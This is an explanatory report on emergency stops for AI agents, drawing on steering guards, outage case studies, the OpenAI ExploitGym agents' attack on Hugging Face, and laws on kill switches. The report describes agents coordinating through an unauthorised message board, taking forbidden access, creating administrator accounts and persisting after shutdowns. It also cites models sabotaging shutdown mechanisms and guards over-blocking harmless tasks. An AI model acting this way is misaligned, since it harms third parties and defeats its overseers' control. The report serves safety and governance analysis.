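Check Point proposes *agentic steering* as an alternative to most stops. As ETN describes it, the system compares each action an agent proposes with the agent's original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones, and tries to offer the agent a safe way to continue. For example, if the refund agent tried to read another customer's order, the system would block the attempt and direct the agent to the right order.

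Check Point wants an immediate automatic stop for an agent that an attacker has hijacked. For an agent that pursues its task too stubbornly, which it considers much more common, it wants steering instead. In its experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no protection. ETN gives no figures and notes that this was a research setting, not a test of a commercial product, so the claim needs support from other sources.

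Some independent work supports telling an agent why its action was blocked. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer. The guard blocks an action and returns a short explanation, and the agent then proposes another action from the same point. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tracks how data moves through an agent's work and gives the agent feedback specific to the rule it was about to break. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without any defence.

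Other guards interfered far more with harmless tasks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that also gave the agent feedback. Across six kinds of work, it cut the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9 to 2.5 percent, but the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell from 60.2 to 24.3 percent. Feedback alone evidently doesn't prevent this loss. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guard called AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 16 percent to zero, but the rate of useful work fell from 60 to 28 percent.

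*TACT-Bench* (2026) suggests that the choice of what to block matters a lot. It compared two guards on calls that change data:

| | Tool-Guard | PG-Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Checked calls that the guard blocked | 7.1% | 32.2% |
| Harmless episodes with at least one block | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Blocked episodes that still reached a safe outcome | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Blocks by the first guard usually worked as corrections, but the second guard issued a block in about a quarter of harmless episodes. Steering therefore reduces the harm of a needless intervention only if the guard is accurate, and a shop should measure both on its own claims before relying on steering.

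Steering can't replace stopping a hijacked agent, because an attacker can try again after each refusal. If 2.5 percent of attempts succeeded and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 30 would have a 53 percent chance of at least one success. When an agent tries to access the wrong record, nobody can be sure at first whether it is repeating a mistake or has been hijacked. Even Strands Agents, whose toolkit includes steering, recommends a separate hard guardrail for when steering isn't enough.

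The shop could combine steering and halting by counting refusals. The enforcement point would steer the agent after the first refusal, and after the third in the same session it would halt the session and alert the person on duty. Halting at the first refusal would be too strict, because even at Tool-Guard's rate, a shop with 10,000 honest claims a day would cut off about 260 of those customers.

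## How kill switches have performed in real incidents

Most public records of emergency stops are about ordinary software. The cases at Knight Capital, Google and Cloudflare involved no AI, but in each a fault spread faster than people could follow. In a fourth case, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. We can't tell from these cases how often kill switches succeed, because companies usually publish detailed reports only when a stop was slow or went wrong.

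### Knight Capital had no procedure for stopping

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the parts to exchanges, began sending unintended orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the incident.

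The fault lay in a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The function used a counter to tell when a customer's order was complete and it should stop sending orders. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function ran and had no way to tell when to stop. The refund shop would face the same danger if it retired version 12 but left it installed, with an old launch flag that could still start it.

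Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy.

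Knight's limit on the positions was $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within a second, and one at $200 million within a minute and a half. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router.

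The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff therefore searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made things worse because incoming orders then triggered the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading without the correct diagnosis that a rollback requires.

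The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so this is the regulator's account of the case.

### Google's red button took 40 minutes

On 12 June 2025 many Google services began rejecting requests. Google's full incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Service Control does much the same job as an enforcement point for agents.

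Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control, releasing it one region at a time. The release caused no problems because the faulty code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and no region had one yet. Then an automated update added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed and restarted repeatedly in every region.

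The new check came with a "red button" that could turn it off. Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes of the start of the incident and had found the cause within 10. The button was ready to roll out at about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40. Turning off the check therefore took about half an hour after engineers found the cause, even though the switch was already built. Google gives no reason for the 15 minutes it took to get the button ready.

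The button ended the crashes, but in large regions such as us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. The copies lacked *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after each failure. Engineers had to slow the restarts and divert traffic to other databases, and full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The other regions needed about two hours, according to the shorter report that Google (2025) published first.

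Releasing the refund agent after a stop could cause the same rush, with 500 instances reading the order database at once. If the runtime started them at random moments over five minutes, an average of fewer than two a second would begin reading the database.

The outage also took down Google's status page, so the company's first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. The shop should therefore run its kill switch and alarms on systems that don't depend on the platform hosting its agents.

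A red button does not replace a gradual launch. Google says a feature flag, which would have turned on the new check project by project, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) finds it odd that Google had a red button but no feature flag, since in the blogger's experience engineers build red buttons on top of feature flags.

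### Cloudflare's kill switch caused the outage

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. On 5 December 2025, a kill switch meant to turn off one minor tool disrupted about 28 percent of the web traffic the company handles. The disruption lasted about 25 minutes.

According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually rolling out protection against a newly published security hole when they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't cope with the change. Nobody needed the tool then, and customers' traffic didn't depend on it, so they followed their written procedure and turned it off with the kill switch.

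Cloudflare's firewall works through a list of rules for every request. Most rules do something simple, such as blocking the request or logging it. An "execute" rule runs a second list of rules, and the testing tool used one of these. The failure then went as follows:

1. The kill switch disabled the "execute" rule.
2. The firewall correctly skipped the rule, so the second list never ran and produced no results.
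3. At the end, the firewall collected the results of all its rules. Its code assumed that every "execute" rule had some.
4. This rule had none, so the program hit an error and the visitor got an error message instead of the website.

Cloudflare had used the kill switch successfully in earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule, and the bug had been in the code for years. The bug affected only websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard set of rules. The newer version kept working. It is written in Rust, a programming language that catches this kind of mistake.

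The command went out at 08:47 and had reached every server by 08:48. Automated alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reversed the command at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The command and its reversal took about two of the 25 minutes to spread, while 21 minutes passed between the alerts and the reversal.

### When a stop should go everywhere at once

Cloudflare has a system that releases software gradually and checks that servers are healthy before continuing. The kill switch used a different system, which changes settings across the whole network within seconds. A similar rapid change had caused a longer outage on 18 November, and the company was still building staged rollouts for such changes when the second outage happened. Google also plans to spread policy data in steps. Congdon (2025) argues in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* that a global change is always much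 riskier than the same change made gradually, and suggests that Google question whether quotas need to update everywhere at once.

An emergency stop is different because waiting can cost money. Suppose the refund shop tried every stop on five instances for a minute before extending it to the other 495. If the bank's fraud report is true, that minute costs $9,900. Suppose also that a faulty stop command could take down the shop's whole website for 25 minutes, at $5,000 a minute, and that the trial would reveal the fault in time to prevent this $125,000 loss. The trial is then worthwhile only if the command has more than about an 8 percent chance of being faulty.

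But the person on duty isn't sure the fraud is real. If there is a 20 percent chance that it is, the minute costs about $1,600 on average, allowing for the sales that continue if it isn't, and the break-even falls to 1.3 percent. A stop that staff test regularly should be safer than that, but one that has never been used on this kind of agent may not be.

Cloudflare could have switched off its testing tool in stages with almost no downside, because the tool was doing no harm. The shop could have one command that switches things off everywhere at once, for use only when harm is under way, and another that switches them off in stages. But the emergency command would then get little everyday use, so the shop would have to test it deliberately.

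Both companies also decided that some checks should fail open. That makes sense for a quota, since a few hours of overuse do less harm than a worldwide outage, but it is harder to justify for a stop list. Cloudflare's other remedy, returning to the last good settings when new ones are corrupt, doesn't suit a stop list either, because the last good list doesn't contain the newest stop. The shop's software should check that a stop order is complete when someone enters it, and show any error immediately so they can correct it.

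### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted information about how the test was scored. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

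The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. METR didn't examine how the company responded, so OpenAI is the only source for most of the response times.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they needn't stop it |
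| 5 July | After a shared service crashed, staff found that agents had taken it over, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI got an alert about its own systems at 12:03 UTC and began stopping runs at 17:37 |
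| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and blocked ExploitGym |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more version that they had since found |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. In the clearest example, staff traced the 27 June alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. Halting a test delays research but doesn't cut off any customers, so by the stopping inequality, even a small chance of serious harm would have justified halting this one.

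The shutdown on 5 July interrupted the agents, but OpenAI restarted the evaluations before it understood what had happened. The managers in charge of incident response didn't yet know how much the agents' communication mattered. METR reports that OpenAI had replaced the shared service and erased the old messages, yet agents set up a new message board within about a day of the restart. According to OpenAI, the model that did this had been in training while earlier agents were using such a board. If it learned the habit then, erasing the messages couldn't have removed it.

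Nobody has established what stopped most of the attackers. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process killed them but didn't confirm this. OpenAI dates its first alert to 19 July, so the shutdown was probably not a response to the attack.

The agents also had their own rules for holding back or vetoing risky steps, but nothing enforced those rules. In one case an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a proposal and then went ahead.

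Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access without knowing whose agents they were. Its timeline runs from 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company still couldn't name the model when it disclosed the intrusion. Blocking access protects a victim quickly, but it doesn't stop the agents. METR quotes one agent that mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered.

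Agents were still active inside OpenAI six days later. On 19 July, the first attempts to stop the runs came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and by then agents had extended their control over the company's research systems. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Some of the agents ran on a different model and reused material that earlier ones had left behind, so ending a run doesn't necessarily end its effects.

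The stop also covered too little at first. Blocking ExploitGym halted one test, but the same models were running in other work. OpenAI took three more days to shut down the known copies and another six to find the last one. The refund shop would have the same problem if it blocked refunds while version 12 kept answering emails from a server nobody had listed.

OpenAI is working on tools that can halt evaluations by workload, agent or task across the whole company, and on a way to end a run automatically if on-call staff don't answer an alert. It says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved its methods for detecting this behaviour after studying this incident, so the claim, even if true, is little evidence of how well they would work on an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert also would not have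 been enough if staff had judged it as they did on 27 June.

### Time to notice and time to stop

The table compares how long people took to notice each fault with how long they then took to stop it.

| Incident | Software | Time to notice | Time from noticing to stopping | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Ordinary | Almost none once trading began, but staff had missed 89 minutes of warnings | About 45 minutes | Staff, without a set procedure |
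| Google Cloud | Ordinary | Up to 2 minutes | About 38 minutes, with a longer recovery | The red button |
| Cloudflare | Ordinary | 3 minutes | 22 minutes | Reversing the kill command |
| OpenAI's shared service, June to July | AI agents | About a day after agents took it over | 8 days | Shutting down the service |
| Hugging Face | AI agents | Part of the 4.5 days | 4.5 days in all | A mass shutdown of unknown cause, then loss of access |
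| OpenAI's systems, 19 July | AI agents | Unknown | More than 5.5 hours | Ending the runs |

Google and Cloudflare noticed their faults within minutes because customers' requests were failing. OpenAI's agents did most of their damage while their tests appeared to be running normally, and the company properly investigated the shared service only after the service crashed. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack 11 days after their first action against Hugging Face. A faster switch would have made little difference during those days, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was an attack to stop.

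In the ordinary cases, most of the delay came before anyone gave an effective order. Cloudflare's reversal reached its whole network in about a minute, roughly the AEGIS draft's limit for a kill switch, but the outage lasted 25 minutes. With the same delays, the refund fleet would take 1.26 million actions between the alert and the order, and at most 60,000 while the order spread, so the shop would gain more from shortening the time before the order. At Google, the rollout took about 15 minutes, so both the rollout and the delay before it needed shortening.

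### Testing the stop before an emergency

Cloudflare's experience shows that a kill switch's good record gives little reassurance. Suppose that one in 50 uses of a kill switch involves an unusual kind of rule. A company that has used its switch 20 times without trouble would still have a 67 percent chance of never having tried it on that kind of rule.

The shop can instead list the combinations and test them all. The list might cover five scopes for a stop (an instance, a version, a session, one customer's agents, or everything), five kinds of action (a lookup, an email, a payment, a delegated task, or a script on another server), and three states (idle, waiting for approval, or halfway through). At 20 seconds each, the 75 combinations take 25 minutes to test, which is short enough to do before every release.

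Each test needs to confirm that the target stopped and that everything else kept working. Cloudflare's command would have passed the first check, since the firewall skipped the rule as intended, but failed the second.

The tests should also include faulty data. Google's new check passed its regional rollout because no region had a policy that would trigger the bug. The shop could enter a stop with a blank target, an unknown version number or a missing reason, and see whether the enforcement points keep running. It should also try to start retired versions through every old flag, a test that might have exposed Knight's forgotten function.

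### Drills on the live system

It takes a drill on the live fleet, rather than a test on a copy of the system, to find out whether the person on duty will answer the phone and whether the switch works under full load. The drill can begin by telling that person about an invented fault. Someone should record when the alert went out, when the person gave the order, when any enforcement point last accepted an action, and when service returned to normal. The time from alert to order measures how quickly people respond, and the time from order to last accepted action measures how quickly the order takes effect across the fleet. The time from then until normal service would reveal a restart problem like Google's.

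Some drills should run during the busiest hours, since Knight's monitoring lagged when trading was heaviest. Others should run with one enforcement point cut off from the network. If 60 drills in a row finish within 30 seconds, the shop can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of stops would take longer under the same conditions. Completing 60 weekly drills takes more than a year, so a few successes shouldn't count as proof.

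A drill that halts the whole fleet for two minutes costs the shop $1,000, so monthly drills cost $12,000 a year. Since the fraud costs $10,000 a minute, the drills pay for themselves if they shorten one real emergency a year by a little over a minute. Most drills need to halt only one instance, so they can cost less.

Drills can cause damage too. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight used test data in a weekend failure-recovery drill. One of its trading desks kept using the data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Every drill therefore needs a final check that the test data is gone and the practice stop is no longer active.

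The SEC also criticised Knight's response to that loss. The company fixed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but didn't ask whether other systems could also send faulty orders. If a drill shows that the refund agent's background scripts keep running after a stop, the shop should also look for scripts that its other agents have started.

OpenAI plans to test its defences continually, using automated probes and its own models as attackers. These tests can show whether a barrier or an alarm works, but the mistake on 27 June was one of judgement. The shop could help staff practise judgement by giving them the first few facts from old alerts, some serious and some harmless, and asking whether they would stop the agents. Without the harmless alerts, staff would learn to answer "stop" every time.

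## What laws and standards require

As of early December 2026, no AI law in force in the European Union or the United States requires the shop to be able to stop its refund agent. Financial firms have been required for years to be able to stop their trading algorithms. The EU has passed a similar requirement for high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't apply until December 2027. American proposals covering the largest AI developers are still bills and recommendations. Few organisations seem to have built a kill switch voluntarily. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

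### In force: rules for trading algorithms

The most precise kill-switch rule is Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Each firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The rule does not cover completed trades. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can stop one source of orders without stopping the rest.

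A companion regulation requires the venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders themselves if, for example, a technical fault prevents the firm from doing so. The shop's equivalent would be a payment service that could cancel every unpaid refund that version 12 had submitted.

The regulation sets no deadline in seconds for the cancellation, but a firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Firms must also review their algorithms and controls every year. The review resembles a renewal, except that an algorithm's permission doesn't lapse automatically if the review is late.

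The US Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block an order before it gets there if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. The broker must review the controls annually, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight Capital's settlement was over breaches of this rule. Unlike the EU regulation, the rule doesn't expressly require a function that cancels orders already waiting at an exchange. The shop would want both kinds of control, because blocking suspicious refunds in advance doesn't help recall one that looked normal when it went through.

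Regulators could be this precise because a trading order has a standard form and waits at a trading venue that will cancel it on request. Lawmakers could probably write a similar rule for agents' payments. A rule for emails would be harder to write because emails aren't held in a queue for long.

### Passed but mostly not yet applicable: the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a stop function only for high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machines. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that assesses whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments could well be.

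Article 14 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to build it so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The deployer, the company that uses the system, has to assign competent people to oversee it. The Act sets no time limit for the halt and has no specific rule for helpers or half-finished work, although a firm can hardly bring a system to a safe state without considering both.

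The Act also covers retirement. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it back from existing ones or puts it out of use. A deployer that believes its use of the system creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend that use. National authorities can order a withdrawal or recall, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. That deadline suits a defective product but is far too long for a runaway agent, so the deployer's duty to suspend use matters more in an emergency.

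These duties fit drift-triggered retirement fairly well, since providers must also monitor their systems after selling them. But drift that costs the shop money without breaching the Act doesn't trigger any of these duties.

Under the Act, an outside assessor's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for products, and the provider can extend it only after a new assessment. But for most of the listed uses, the provider may assess its own system, in which case there is no certificate to expire.

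The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the Act has let the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Article 93 covers models themselves, including the one behind the refund agent, whereas Article 14 covers systems built for particular uses.

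### Bills in Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would bind a company that runs a covered AI system, or a system that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

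Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill sets no numerical deadline for the shutdown, but the company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order, and the government would then check.

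A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to court within 60 days of the order. Breaking the rules on orders could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but about 15 percent of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

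The bill's definition of an incident is both too broad and too narrow. It includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that covers a model that persists with a harmless misunderstanding, and the main safeguard is that an order must be proportionate. Yet it excludes anything in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. The bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the whole run qualified. The final text should end the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

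The bill contains no expiry date and no duty to retire a model. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so it could bring the model back. The bill doesn't specify what evidence would justify lifting the order.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, comes closer to the shop's situation because it concerns agents on an organisation's own network. It would require the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding every agent, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring it, and revoking its access "at any time", according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Only federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into the agents they buy and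 deploy, so the shop could ignore the standards unless it sold to the government.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave the decision to use it with the developer. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Size thresholds like those in Lieu's bill would largely address this concern, since the maker of such software would rarely meet them. ITPro reports that Tom Kean introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House a week later.

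The Hugging Face case shows a drawback of leaving the switch with the developer. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June but decided not to. A government order could override such a decision only if the government knew about the alert.

These four bills are unlikely to pass. In September, Semafor described a separate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and Cruz said it would address biological and nuclear threats. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin judges that Congress doesn't yet have the votes to pass rules as strong as California's proposals over a presidential veto. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

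### California's order and recommendations

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). SB 53, which he signed in 2025 and which is now in force, requires developers of large models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), but it doesn't require a kill switch.

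The executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026 required state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). It didn't require a kill switch or impose any other obligation on developers.

The agencies' report also proposes requiring developers to have independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state would step in when a system poses an imminent danger that its developer "cannot or will not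 contain". Officials would need compelling evidence, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. An order would take effect at once, even if the developer challenged it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

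California's officials could therefore act on a threat, while Lieu's bill requires an incident first. California's plan also covers the end of a shutdown, which the federal bill doesn't address. The law should require a test of the repair before an order is lifted because, as with the shop's own stops, the absence of new harm shouldn't be enough.

The report would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline would help only after a developer recognises an incident. OpenAI, for example, did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

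None of this is law, and California's unfinished bills lapsed on 30 November. The new legislature meets briefly on 7 December and then not until 4 January, so the lobbying expert Chris Micheli expects it to take up AI regulation in January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Newsom plans a further order so that agencies can prepare for laws that haven't passed yet. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

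### Voluntary guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. Under Manage 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use, and people should know who is responsible for using them. Govern 1.7 covers taking systems out of service safely. Together they address drift and retirement more directly than Lieu's bill does, but they don't set an expiry date or specify how fast a system must be stopped.

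The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, extends the framework to agents. It recommends automatic emergency shutdown when a measurement crosses a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards against agents that try to avoid being shut down. It also recommends that a person review an agent after a certain time or number of calls to other software.

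Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues that these review checkpoints come too late, because an agent has already taken the steps that matter by the time it reaches one. The criticism applies equally to a shutdown that waits for a threshold. The article instead proposes a gate at which a person approves risky actions before they happen. It also promotes its author's catalogue of 48 controls, so he has an interest in finding gaps.

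He is right about single actions that nobody can reverse. Suppose the shop set a checkpoint after every 100 actions, which a refund instance would reach in 50 seconds. If the instance's third action had emailed one customer's address to another, the review would come too late, and only a check before the email could have prevented it.

He is wrong to treat a gate as a replacement. Each of the fraud ring's refunds was small and within policy, so a gate for risky actions would have let them through. People couldn't have approved every refund either, because the fleet pays 50 a second. Only a running total would have shown that something was wrong. A threshold acts after the first harm, but it can still prevent most of the damage when it builds up over many actions. The article also argues that agents don't work in separate steps at which a person could intervene, yet its gate has to interrupt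 them before an action.

The article makes two further objections to the shutdown advice. First, the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100 but, the article argues, doesn't explain how a kill switch would keep working against such a model. Second, stopping an agent doesn't stop the helpers it has started. Both criticisms are fair, because the guidance names a goal without a mechanism for reaching it. An enforcement point that the agent can't reach, and that checks the whole chain of delegation, would deal with much of both problems.

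### Hosted models, company agents and published weights

A stop order can target a model that a developer runs on its own servers, the agents of one company, or every copy of a model whose weights the developer has published. The table shows which of these each law or standard would cover.

| Text | Developer's hosted model | One company's agents | Every copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
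| EU and US trading rules | No | Yes, if they place trades | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 20 | As part of a high-risk system | Yes, if they are high-risk | No, only copies in high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes | Only by removing their model | No, though it can restrict further supply |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Only by removing their model | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No | Yes, at federal agencies and contractors | No, only copies running agents on those networks |
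| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes, if the developer decides to | Only by removing their model | No |
| California's recommendations | Yes | Only by removing their model | No |
| NIST and Berkeley guidance | If the developer adopts it | If the company adopts it | No |

Removing a model doesn't stop scripts that are already running or agents that can switch to a second provider. That is acceptable if the problem is in the first model, but if an attacker controls the agents, the shop has to stop them itself.

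No order to a developer can halt the copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Lieu's bill covers a company only if it offers the model as a service, so it leaves out those that only publish weights, although the Secretary could take published weights into account when updating the definitions. Even if a law did cover those companies, the copies would still have to be found. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". A built-in expiry date wouldn't help either, because whoever runs the copy controls the clock and can delete the check. A government's best chance to prevent harm from an open-weight model therefore comes before publication. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring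 company Evoke Security, compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet and advises companies to control their own agents and block hostile ones.

### Services that depend on a halted model

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a mandated shutdown could disrupt business processes overnight, and could do economic harm if officials ordered one too readily or without clear standards. A company that uses its own kill switch mainly harms itself and its customers, but an order against a large developer would affect every business that uses its model. ITPro adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models.

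Under Lieu's bill, up to seven days could pass between an order and the Secretary's answer to the developer's request for reconsideration. At $500 a minute, stopping the shop's refunds for seven days would cost it about $5 million. Only the developer, not the shop, could challenge the order. The developer would have to notify users "to the extent practicable", possibly after the model had stopped.

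An order need not mean a full shutdown. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary would consider slowing the service, disabling a single capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The bill also requires the Secretary to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and to keep every order proportionate to the incident. California's recommendation is stricter, because it would allow only the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

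The shop needs a fallback anyway, because models also become unavailable during outages and after scheduled withdrawals. If it had already tested a version of the refund agent on another provider's model and could switch in 20 minutes, the same order would cost it about $10,000. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends in ITPro that companies list which processes depend on which provider and plan a fallback for the most important ones.

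A fallback works less well when everyone needs it at once. If an order halted one of the largest models, thousands of companies might switch to the same competitor within the hour and overload it. An official who could choose between halting a model and disabling one capability should weigh the extra load that a halt would put on the remaining providers. Hospitals and power companies may need reserved capacity elsewhere, or a way to work without AI for a week. None of the American proposals clearly requires them to have either.
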